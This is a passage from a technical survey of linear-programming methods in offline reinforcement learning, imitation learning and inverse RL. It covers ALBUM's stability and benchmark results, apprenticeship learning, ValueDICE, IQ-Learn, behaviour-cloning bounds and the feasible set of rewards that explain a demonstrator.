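Their default settings are $\gamma=0.995$, $K=10$, $\omega_Q=0.1$, $\omega_V=0.05$, $\lambda_B=\lambda_E=2.5$ and $\lambda_K=1$. With these values, the left side is 2.01 and the right side is 0.15. If the gradient also passed through $y_K$, the term $2\lambda_K$ would become $2\lambda_K(1-\gamma^K)$, and the left side would be only 0.11. So with the default settings, the loss as written has no minimum. ALBUM is stable because its update is not the true gradient of the loss. The exactness theorem does not apply to ALBUM. Yang and colleagues prove that, for deterministic transitions and under further conditions, the program's solution is a stationary point of the update. They do not prove that training reaches it.

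ALBUM trains a simple Gaussian policy to choose actions with high $Q$ and penalizes it for departing from the recorded action. As in OptiDICE, this last step evaluates a network at actions outside the data.

Yang and colleagues tested ALBUM on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots that walk through mazes, play football, move cubes and solve puzzles. They used ten task families with five tasks each, and trained with eight random seeds for a million gradient steps. The table compares ALBUM's success rates, in percent, with those of FQL and ReBRAC, two of the ten baselines, whose scores come from an earlier paper. ReBRAC has a Gaussian policy like ALBUM's, while FQL has a more flexible policy. Both baselines fit their values by bootstrapped regression.

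| Task family | ALBUM | FQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large | 89.8 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| antmaze-giant | 28.1 | 8.6 | 26.2 |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 35.5 | 57.4 | 21.8 |
| humanoidmaze-large | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| antsoccer-arena | 36.1 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| cube-single | 83.2 | 95.8 | 90.6 |
| cube-double | 13.3 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| scene | 64.4 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| puzzle-3x3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 21.6 |
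| puzzle-4x4 | 20.6 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Average | 43.4 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

ALBUM and FQL are level on average, but ALBUM is well ahead on puzzle-3x3 and the ant mazes and well behind on football, cube-double and the medium humanoid maze. ALBUM has half as many parameters as FQL and takes 44% less time per training step. On five of the families, though, two recent methods that assign values to whole sequences of actions averaged 42.6% and 40.4%, compared with 37.5% for ALBUM.

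Some of the weak results come from slow learning. On humanoidmaze-medium, ALBUM's success rate rose to 85.7% after three million steps, though the baselines did not get the extra training. On humanoidmaze-large, the value network had learned nothing useful on the task examined. It assigned −199.5 to every state, almost exactly the value of never reaching the goal.

Bootstrapped methods usually need a target network, which is a slowly changing copy of the value network that keeps the regression targets steady. They also usually need a second value network to counter overestimation. ALBUM uses neither. Removing both from the baselines lowered average success on three tasks by 90% for ReBRAC and 49% for FQL. Adding a second value network to ALBUM changed its success rate by less than one point.

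ALBUM's learned values do not solve the linear program. They satisfied the one-step Bellman constraint on only 50% to 81% of the samples, so they cannot be used to certify how good the policy is. They also don't match the program's solution in the empirical process. On one scene task, 4% of the recorded trajectories reach the goal, while ALBUM's policy reaches it 93% of the time. The in-sample optimum cannot explain this gain when no recorded states coincide.

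### A redundant constraint that training needs

The $K$-step constraints are redundant in theory, but ALBUM fails without them on the three tasks in this table. Success rates are in percent.

| $\lambda_B=\lambda_E$ | $\lambda_K$ | antmaze-large, task 1 | scene, task 2 | puzzle-3x3, task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
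| 250 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The second row violates the drift condition, and the average value on the ant maze falls to about −5.9 million. With $\lambda_K=0$, the condition requires $\lambda_B$ to be at least 30. The last two rows satisfy it and their values stay bounded, but their policies still fail.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to how slowly information about distant rewards travels. For an idealised tabular update with deterministic transitions, they prove that a one-step constraint shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, while a $K$-step constraint can shrink it by $\gamma^K$ if the recorded actions are good. With $\gamma=0.995$ and $K=10$, the $K$-step constraint can halve the error in about 14 rounds, compared with 138 for the one-step constraint. Their maps of the learned values support this explanation. With the $K$-step term,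 high values spread out from the goal, but without it the values were still almost uniform after a million steps.

The ablation does not completely isolate the cause of failure, because large one-step penalties are harmful even with the $K$-step term. At $\lambda_B=\lambda_E=10$ and $\lambda_K=1$, success on the same three tasks was 13.0%, 10.2% and 0.0%. Without the $K$-step term, small penalties let the values diverge, but large ones may fail because of their size rather than because the term is missing. The term also matters less on some tasks. On a cube-single task, ALBUM without it reached 66.0% with a one-step coefficient of 1,000, compared with 89.8% at the default settings.

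More steps are not always better. On the puzzle task, success was 65.2% with $K=5$, 93.0% with $K=10$ and 26.2% with $K=20$. The tabular analysis doesn't predict the drop. Adding the $K$-step penalties to IQL, a regression-based method, did not help on any of the three tasks, so the penalties seem to work only with a loss that pulls the values down.

### Random transitions

All of these losses apply a convex function to a quantity that depends on the next state, and the data usually contain one next state per record. Let $T=r+\gamma v(s')$ be the target computed from a single record. The correct hinge penalty is $[\mathbb E[T]-Q]_+$, but averaging over records gives $\mathbb E\big[[T-Q]_+\big]$. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

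$$\mathbb E\big[[T-Q]_+\big]\;\ge\;\big[\mathbb E[T]-Q\big]_+.$$

The two sides are equal if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise the sampled loss can penalise values that satisfy the true constraint, pushing them up.

Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, with $\gamma=0.5$. The target is 0 or 1, so the true action value is 0.5. At $Q=0.5$ there is no violation, but half the records have a violation of 0.5, and the average penalty is $0.25\lambda$. Raising $Q$ further adds $\omega_Q$ to the loss per unit and saves $\lambda\Pr(T>Q)$. The minimum is therefore where

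$$\Pr(T>Q)=\frac{\omega_Q}{\lambda}.$$

If only these two terms are considered, ALBUM's values of 0.1 and 2.5 put $Q$ at the 96th percentile of the targets instead of at their mean. In the example, $Q$ rises to 1, so the learner would prefer this gamble to an action that is certain to be worth 0.7. The exactness theorem calls for a larger $\lambda$, which pushes $Q$ even closer to the luckiest outcome.

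The $K$-step penalties have the same problem, because a lucky recorded path is no longer a lower bound on the value of its first action. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave random transitions to future work. The effect is more extreme with the log barrier, because the sampled slack has to be positive for every record, so $Q$ must exceed the best outcome recorded after the action. Lee, Yang and Park prove that their sampled loss is an upper bound on the correct loss.

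Lee, Jeon and colleagues prove the same for OptiDICE. Maximising separately for each record gives the same state-action pair a different density ratio, and so a different weight, for each next state. The program can then put weight on the lucky transitions and none on the unlucky ones, as if the policy could choose between them.

The saddle-point objective avoids this bias because one next state per record is enough to estimate the objective without bias. However, it requires training a second network for $w$, which the closed-form solution made unnecessary.

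## Imitating a demonstrator through the dual program

Demonstrations contain no rewards, so the dual program has no objective to maximise. Its constraints still describe every occupancy measure that a policy can have. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's occupancy measure $d^E$ by counting state-action pairs, discounting later steps. Imitation then means finding a feasible $d$ that compares well with $d^E$.

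### The apprenticeship game

Abbeel and Ng posed one version of the problem in 2004, with driving as an example. A good driver trades off speed, safety and comfort, but the exact trade-off is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng therefore assumed that the reward is a combination $r_w=\sum_i w_i r_i$ of $k$ known features, with unknown weights $w_i$. The goal is to find a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator's whatever the weights are.

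Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this into a game in which the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it compare worst with the demonstrator. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on one feature, so the value of the game is

$$B^*=\max_{d}\,\min_{i}\;r_i^\top(d-d^E),$$

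where $d$ ranges over occupancy measures. It is never negative, because the learner can always copy the demonstrator.

The value of the game can be positive if the demonstrator is bad. Suppose that in the two-state example one feature is 1 for staying in state 1, the other is 1 for staying in state 2, and the demonstrator always moves. The demonstrator scores 0 on both features. The occupancy measure $d=(1/3,1/3,1/3,0)$, which comes from leaving state 1 half the time and then staying in state 2, scores 1/3 on both. The learner beats the demonstrator by 1/3 per step under every mixture of the features. This is possible because a mixture never gives either feature negative weight. If we add the negative of each feature to the list, the value falls to 0 and the learner has to copy the demonstrator.

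### A single linear program

Syed and Schapire's algorithm plays the game over many rounds. In each round, it solves the decision problem for the current weights, then raises the weights of the features on which the resulting policy does badly. The number of rounds grows like $\log k/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)^2$. The output is a probability distribution over policies, from which the learner draws one at the start and follows it from then on.

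Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with one program. One inequality per feature can replace the minimum, just as one per action replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation, so the game becomes

$$\max_{d,\,B}\;B\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i^\top d-\hat\rho_i\ge B\;\;(i=1,\dots,k),\qquad Md=(1-\gamma)\mu_0,\qquad d\ge0.$$

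Here $\hat\rho_i$ is the demonstrator's average score on feature $i$, estimated from the demonstrations, and $B$ is the learner's smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature. The remaining constraints are those of the dual program. Normalising $d$ gives a single policy instead of a random choice among several, and its advantage falls short of the best possible by at most a small multiple of the error in $\hat\rho$.

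Both methods were timed on grids divided into regions, with one feature per region. The table gives the seconds each method took to find a policy whose value was at least 95% of the demonstrator's. For these times, the repeated method used policy iteration.

| Grid | Regions | Repeated solving | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35.3 | 8.6 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,469.6 | 588.6 |
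| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402.1 | 11.1 |

The speed-up is modest with few features and more than a hundredfold with many. It comes from solving a single linear program instead of a new problem in every round. When Syed and colleagues kept the rounds but used a linear program in each, the 48 × 48 grid with 64 regions took 792 seconds.

The single program did worse when the demonstrator was far from optimal. In a driving simulator, one demonstrator drove as fast as possible and often hit other cars. Averaged over random weights, this demonstrator's value was 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear program's policy and 9.83 for the repeated method's. No policy can beat this demonstrator on speed, so $B^*=0$, and any policy that matches the speed without doing worse on the other features solves the program. Among these policies, the program does not favor those with fewer collisions, which Syed and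 colleagues describe as a failure to break ties.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

The program needs the matrix $M$, which demonstrations only partly reveal. The scores $\hat\rho_i$ are much easier to estimate. According to *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021), $8\ln(4k/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ trajectories are enough to keep their contribution to the error within the target $\epsilon$ with high probability. For $k=64$ features, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 6,800 trajectories, and doubling the number of features adds only about 550.

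Kamoutsi and colleagues begin with the companion of Syed and colleagues' program, which in this report's notation is

$$\min_{v,\,w}\;(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v-r_w^\top d^E\quad\text{subject to}\quad M^\top v\ge r_w,\quad w\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

This program is the primal program with the reward weights as extra variables. Its objective is the duality gap between $v$ and the demonstrator's occupancy measure under the reward $r_w$. If the demonstrator is optimal for some mixture, the smallest gap is zero, and the solutions give every such mixture. In the two-state example, the smallest gap is 1/3, with weights of 1/3 on staying in state 1 and 2/3 on staying in state 2.

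To handle large problems, they combine the two programs into the saddle-point problem

$$\max_d\min_{v,\,w}\;(d-d^E)^\top(r_w-M^\top v)$$

and restrict $d$ to mixtures of $p$ given distributions and $v$ to combinations of given features. Each round takes one gradient step on all three variables. After a number of rounds of order $p/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithms and the bound on $v$, the policy is at most $\epsilon$ worse per step than the demonstrator, plus an approximation error. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears in the bound.

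The approximation error can be a serious obstacle because the features must represent the value function of whatever policy the algorithm ends up with, which nobody knows in advance. Kamoutsi and colleagues require the features to represent only one optimal value function, but they also assume "coherence", meaning that the value features can detect every violation of the flow constraint. Without coherence, a violation can go undetected, as in the example with states A, B and C, where two states had the same value.

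This method needs a simulator, so it isn't offline, although Yang and colleagues cite it alongside offline methods. The demonstrations are fixed, but every gradient step uses the simulator to get the next state after a state-action pair that the algorithm chooses.

*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods for linear MDPs, one that interacts with the environment and one that does not. The interactive method penalises moving far from the previous round's solution. It can then find the reward weights and action values together by minimising one smooth convex function, instead of training two networks against each other. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ demonstrations and $\epsilon^{-5}$ transitions from its own policies. Each of these policies must also cover all directions of the feature space.

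The offline method takes a single step and penalises distance from the demonstrator's distribution instead. Up to sampling, it minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[v(s)]-\mathbb E_{d^E}[r_w(s,a)]+\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_{d^E}\Big[e^{\eta(r_w(s,a)+\gamma v(s')-Q(s,a))}\Big]$$

over $w$ and $Q$, where $v$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler loss of the previous section, with a learned reward in place of recorded ones. All the averages come from demonstrations and starting states. Even the starting states are optional, because the flow constraint gives $(1-\gamma)\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[v(s)]=\mathbb E_{d^E}[v(s)-\gamma v(s')]$.

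The offline guarantee is much weaker. It requires on the order of $k\epsilon^{-6}$ transitions, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 64 times as much data. However large the dataset is, there is a further error that grows with the fourth root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best apprentice's feature occupancy from the demonstrator's, and vanishes if the two coincide. In the two-state example, with one feature per state-action pair, the divergence is infinite because the best apprentice stays in state 2 and the demonstrator never does. An offline learner can't safely improve on a demonstrator by using actions absent from the data.

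| Method | Needs beyond the demonstrations | Truly offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | the transition probabilities | no |
| Kamoutsi and colleagues | a simulator for any state-action pair | no |
| Viano and colleagues, main method | runs of its own policies | no |
| Viano and colleagues, single step | nothing | yes |

With neural networks, the single-step method was competitive with the best offline methods of the time on three small control tasks. In one run on the Atari game Pong, it reached the demonstrator's level with 200,000 recorded state-action pairs. The tests on simulated robots with continuous actions were not offline, because the learner interacted with the environment.

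### Matching occupancy measures under a divergence

If the opponent in the apprenticeship game may choose any reward between −1 and 1, the learner's worst-case loss equals the total absolute difference between $d$ and $d^E$. The learner is then matching two distributions, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that other measures of distance lead to other algorithms. The best-known is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016), which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and has to run the learner's policy to get the learner's pairs.

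ValueDICE, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this. It starts from a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^E)=\max_x\Big\{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[x(s,a)]-\log\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]\Big\}.$$

Only the first average involves the learner's policy. We can write $x(s,a)=q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[q(s',a')]$, where $a'$ comes from $\pi$. The flow constraint then reduces the first average to $(1-\gamma)\mathbb E[q(s_0,a_0)]$, which requires only starting states. The function $x$ acts as a cost, and $q$ is its long-run total under $\pi$. The learner still minimises over $\pi$ while maximising over $q$.

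IQ-Learn (2021) removes the second network. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does well compared with the best policy, where each policy gets a bonus for randomness. With $v(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the smoothed Bellman equation from the first section implies that any $Q$ is optimal for exactly one reward, $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')]$. The learner can therefore search over $Q$ alone and minimise

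$$(1-\gamma)\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[v(s)]-\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma v(s')\big]+\text{a penalty on the implied reward}.$$

The flow constraint simplifies this too. The first term equals $\mathbb E_{d^E}[v(s)-\gamma v(s')]$, so the next state cancels and what remains is

$$-\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[Q(s,a)-v(s)\big]=-\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big],$$

plus the penalty, where $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-v(s)}$ is the learned policy. This is the loss of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn is cloning with discounted records. The transitions matter only through the penalty, which discourages values of $Q$ that would need large rewards to explain them.

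### One family with offline policy learning

Dual RL (Sikchi et al., 2024) treats imitation and offline policy learning as instances of the previous section's dual program with a divergence term. Fenchel duality turns this program into a loss for neural networks. The instances differ in the reward $r$ and in the reference distribution $\nu$ that the divergence compares with $d$.

DemoDICE (2022) shows how close the two tasks are. It uses a second, imperfect dataset with distribution $d^U$. As *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes, it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^E)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U)$ under the flow constraints and extracts the policy by weighted cloning. Rearranging the logarithms gives

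$$-\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^E)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U)=\mathbb E_d\Big[\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}\Big]-(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(d\|d^U).$$

This is offline policy learning on the second dataset, with a reward that is high where the demonstrator's visitation frequency exceeds that of the data.

| Method | Reward $r$ | Reference $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| offline policy learning | recorded | data distribution |
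| ValueDICE | none | demonstrator |
| IQ-Learn | bonus for randomness | demonstrator |
| DemoDICE | $\log(d^E/d^U)$ | second dataset |

Errors in the estimated ratio carry over into the constructed reward. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) warns that such ratios become ill-conditioned when the second dataset barely covers the demonstrator's behaviour.

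### What survives with neural networks

Kamoutsi and colleagues' bound on the policy's loss also holds for nonlinear functions, provided that the candidate $d$ is always a probability distribution and the values are bounded. The policy is therefore good if training finds a near-saddle point and the networks can represent the right functions. But their proof that gradient steps find such a point requires linear functions.

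Viano and colleagues likewise bound the loss by the optimisation error in each round, and say that this analysis extends to deep networks if every state-action pair has its own feature. With such features, the condition that policies visit every feature direction requires them to visit every pair with probability at least some $\beta$. This $\beta$ cannot exceed one divided by the number of pairs, and part of the bound grows like $1/\beta$, so the bound is vacuous for any problem large enough to need a network. Viano and colleagues consider the results of IQ-Learn and similar methods impressive but their theory limited.

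### When cloning is already enough

Cloning is often said to compound errors because a small mistake takes the learner to a state the demonstrator never visited, where another mistake is more likely. The classical analysis bounds the loss in total reward over $H$ steps by $RH\ln|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest total reward, $\Pi$ is the class of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With a reward of up to 1 per step, the bound grows like $H^2$, which is the usual argument for occupancy matching.

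Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the factor of $H$ for cloning with the logarithmic loss when the demonstrator is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$. The argument is simplest when every policy in $\Pi$ is deterministic. The logarithmic loss then rules out any policy that disagrees with even one recorded action. A policy that disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere along a fraction $q$ of trajectories matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability at most $e^{-qn}$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that matches them all has $q\le\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Such a policy behaves identically to the demonstrator on the other trajectories, so its expected return is lower by at most $Rq$.

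With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, this bounds the loss at 1.7 out of a possible 100. Multiplying by $H$, as the classical analysis does, gives 168, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the horizon.

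The improvement depends on using the same policy parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the dependence on $H$ is quadratic again. For stochastic demonstrators, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions about the policy class, even a learner who can question the demonstrator during training cannot improve on cloning. Occupancy matching on the same demonstrations can't either, since it has less information than that learner.

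In a small problem, matching and cloning give the same answer. If the trajectories are complete and the transition estimates use the same discounting, the empirical occupancy measure satisfies the empirical flow constraints exactly. It is then the program's solution, because its divergence from itself is zero. Normalising it in each state gives the recorded action frequencies, which is also what cloning by counting returns. Neither method has any information about how to act in states outside the data.

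This fits a 2022 finding, reported in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), that ValueDICE's improvement over a strong cloning baseline came entirely from differences in network architecture and regularisation. Comparisons with a weak cloning baseline are therefore poor evidence for occupancy matching.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the guarantee for cloning assumes exact minimisation of the loss, which is infeasible for non-convex policy classes, and that nobody seems to have studied how optimisation errors affect the result.

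### When the programs can do better

Cloning needs a policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy. A saddle-point method can instead exploit simple structure in the environment, even if the demonstrator's policy is complicated. For any policy $\pi$, the flow constraint on $d^E$ gives

$$r^\top d^E-r^\top d^\pi=\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-v^\pi(s)\big].$$

The left side is the learner's loss, and the right side is an average over the demonstrator's states and actions. $Q^\pi$ is unknown, but if a function class contains it, a policy that makes the average small for every function in the class is nearly as good as the demonstrator. If the action values are linear in $k$ features, the learner only needs to match the averages of those $k$ features on the recorded states. It does not need to predict individual actions, and the identity requires no simulator.

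Moulin and colleagues' guarantee for linear action values is of this kind. It requires every policy's action values to be linear in the known features. For nonlinear function classes, the number of samples needed rises from order $\epsilon^{-2}$ to order $\epsilon^{-4}$. Their results give the clearest case in which a saddle-point method can beat cloning on the same data.

The assumption has to cover every policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that if the class contains the demonstrator's action-value function but not those of other policies, then on some problems every offline imitation method needs a number of samples proportional to the number of states, even though the size of the class doesn't depend on the number of states. The identity above suggests why, since it involves the learner's $Q^\pi$. With the roles reversed, the identity uses the demonstrator's action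 values but averages over the states that the learner visits, so the learner has to act in the environment. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a 2026 result that imitation with interaction is efficient in this case.

Information about transitions can also give the programs an advantage over cloning. A learner may be able to use imperfect trajectories to learn how to return to a state that the demonstrator visited, which it cannot learn by cloning the demonstrations alone. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests that a learner may need fewer demonstrations than cloning does if the class of possible rewards is small and it can learn the transitions by interacting with the environment.

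For language models, the transitions are known without interaction because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes work that applied offline inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations normally used for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models performed well on the task while keeping their outputs more diverse, and the method also produced a reward.

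## The set of rewards that explain a demonstrator, and how to choose one

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to find the reward itself, whereas imitation learning considers many rewards only to find a policy that does well under all of them. We use the same pair of programs, but now the demonstrator's occupancy measure $d^E$ is fixed and the reward is unknown. For now, we assume that we know both $d^E$ and the transition probabilities exactly.

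### From optimality conditions to a set

A reward $r$ explains the demonstrator if $d^E$ solves the dual program under $r$. By strong duality, this is true exactly when some $v$ satisfies the Bellman inequalities and has the same objective value as $d^E$. The feasible reward set is therefore

$$\mathcal R(d^E)=\big\{r:\ \text{some } v \text{ satisfies } M^\top v\ge r \text{ and } (1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v=r^\top d^E\big\}.$$

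Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues write the set in this form. The form needs no flow constraint because $d^E$ comes from a real policy and so already satisfies it.

Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$ together because $d^E$ is fixed. If $d$ were also unknown, $r^\top d$ would be a product of two unknowns. Including $v$ also keeps the number of constraints small. With 10 states and 2 actions, the conditions consist of 20 inequalities and one equation, whereas comparing the demonstrator with every deterministic policy would take 1,024 inequalities. Allowing a duality gap of up to $\epsilon$ keeps the conditions linear and gives the rewards under which the demonstrator is within $\epsilon$ of optimal.

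Let $\zeta=M^\top v-r$ be the slack. By complementary slackness, it must be zero at every pair the demonstrator uses, so every feasible reward has the form

$$r=M^\top v-\zeta,\qquad \zeta\ge0,\qquad \zeta(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever } d^E(s,a)>0.$$

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues derive the same form from the Bellman equation in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). One can build a feasible reward by choosing any $v$, computing $M^\top v$, and subtracting any penalties from the actions that the demonstrator avoids. The term $M^\top v$ is the reward shaping from the first section. The dynamics affect only this term, and the demonstrator's behavior affects only which actions can be penalized.

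Metelli and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state. The linear program requires optimality only from the starting states.

The set also has a geometric description. The feasible points of the dual program form a polytope, and $r$ is feasible when no point of it has a higher reward than $d^E$:

$$r^\top(d^E-d)\ge0\quad\text{for every feasible } d.$$

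The vectors with this property form the normal cone of the polytope at $d^E$, a cone because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number leaves it feasible. The normal cone is wide at a corner of the polytope and narrower in the middle of an edge. A demonstrator who mixes two policies therefore reveals more about the reward than one who follows either alone, since both policies must be equally good.

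### The two-state set

In the two-state example, the demonstrator moves out of state 1 and then stays in state 2, so $d^E=(0,0.5,0.5,0)$. The slack is zero at the two pairs in use:

$$v(2)=r(2,\text{stay})+0.5\,v(2),\qquad v(1)=r(1,\text{move})+0.5\,v(2).$$

Hence $v(2)=2\,r(2,\text{stay})$ and $v(1)=r(1,\text{move})+r(2,\text{stay})$. Substituting these into the other two Bellman inequalities gives the whole set:

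$$r(1,\text{stay})\le\frac{r(1,\text{move})+r(2,\text{stay})}{2},\qquad r(2,\text{move})\le1.5\,r(2,\text{stay})-0.5\,r(1,\text{move}).$$

The polytope here is a triangle, and each inequality compares the demonstrator with one of the other two corners. The first holds when always staying is no better than what the demonstrator does, and the second holds when always moving is no better.

The true reward $(0,0,1,0)$ is in the set, because the inequalities become $0\le0.5$ and $0\le1.5$. A constant reward of $k$ turns both inequalities into $k\le k$, so every constant reward, including zero, is also in the set.

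The zero reward and constant rewards are degenerate, since they make the demonstrator optimal only by making every policy optimal. Other degenerate rewards are harder to spot. If the slack is zero everywhere, then $r=M^\top v$, and every policy earns the same return, $r^\top d=(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v$. For example, $v=(0,1)$ gives the reward $(0,-0.5,0.5,1)$, whose four entries all differ, yet every policy that starts in state 1 earns zero. These rewards form a subspace with one dimension per state, so with two actions per state it has half the dimensions of the reward space.

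### Ng and Russell's linear program

The first linear program for this problem came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the transition matrix under the demonstrator's policy and $P_a$ the matrix when every state takes action $a$. The demonstrator's value function is $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the demonstrator's action is best when it leads to the highest expected next value:

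$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

This is the feasible set with $v$ eliminated. In the two-state example it reduces to $R(2)\ge R(1)$.

Degeneracy was the main difficulty from the start. One could demand that the demonstrator's policy be the only optimal one, which excludes the zero reward. But the set is a cone, so a thousandth of the true reward would still pass, and so would a millionth. Ng and Russell instead look for the reward that separates the demonstrator's action most clearly from the next best one:

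$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\big[(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\big](s)-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. One extra variable per state replaces the minimum, as in the apprenticeship game. Without the bound $R_{\max}$, multiplying the reward by a large number would raise the margin without limit. The last term is an L1 penalty, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

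The same rule works for rewards that depend on the action, with the slack as the margin. In the two-state example the total slack at the two avoided actions is

$$2\,r(2,\text{stay})-r(1,\text{stay})-r(2,\text{move}).$$

Let rewards lie between −1 and 1. An entry is nonzero only if it adds more to the margin than the penalty $\lambda$ subtracts. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 the solution is $(-1,0,1,-1)$, for $\lambda$ between 1 and 2 it is $(0,0,1,0)$, and for $\lambda$ above 2 it is zero. The middle range recovers the true reward exactly, but only because the true reward happens to be sparse. The analyst could not identify that range from the demonstrations.

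With infinitely many states, Ng and Russell write the reward as a combination of features. For this case, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also describe using only a sample of the constraints and replacing them with a soft penalty, in case no combination of features makes the demonstrator exactly optimal.

### What the data determine and what the modeller adds

Even with unlimited demonstrations and known dynamics, an analyst can only narrow the reward down to the feasible set. Any further narrowing has to come from something other than the demonstrations and dynamics. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues treat an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a choice function that takes a demonstrator and an environment and picks one member of the set. Two algorithms can therefore select completely different rewards even when both interpret the data correctly.

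The error in a single chosen reward depends on both how well the data determine the set of rewards that explain the demonstrator and how sensibly the algorithm chooses from that set. Analysing the set isolates the first factor. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) shows that, for processes with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1, a small error in the transition probabilities changes the set only slightly. Every reward in the true set is close to some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. Errors in the demonstrator's action frequencies do not affect the set as long as the analyst knows which actions the demonstrator takes with positive probability.

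Common modelling assumptions destroy this stability. Suppose the demonstrator takes the first action, which leads to state $s_+$ with probability $1/2+\epsilon/4$ and otherwise to $s_-$, while every other action leads to each state with probability $1/2$. If rewards may depend only on the state, the demonstrator must like $s_+$ at least as much as $s_-$. If the first action's probability of reaching $s_+$ is instead estimated as $1/2-\epsilon/4$, the preference is reversed. A reward of 1 at $s_+$ and −1 at $s_-$ is feasible under the true probability, but the nearest reward feasible under the estimate is at distance 1, however small $\epsilon$ is. If rewards may also depend on the action, this problem disappears, because a tiny bonus for the first action explains the choice under either probability.

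Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give similar examples for rewards that must stay the same at every step or separate the best action from the others by a fixed margin. These assumptions may be reasonable, and Ng and Russell's program does assume that the reward stays the same at every step. But an analyst who builds them into the set can no longer tell whether a conclusion comes from the data or from the assumptions.

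### The same reward under other dynamics

If the reward only has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the original environment, any non-degenerate member of the set will work. The choice matters when the environment changes, and reuse in new environments is one of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of copying a policy.

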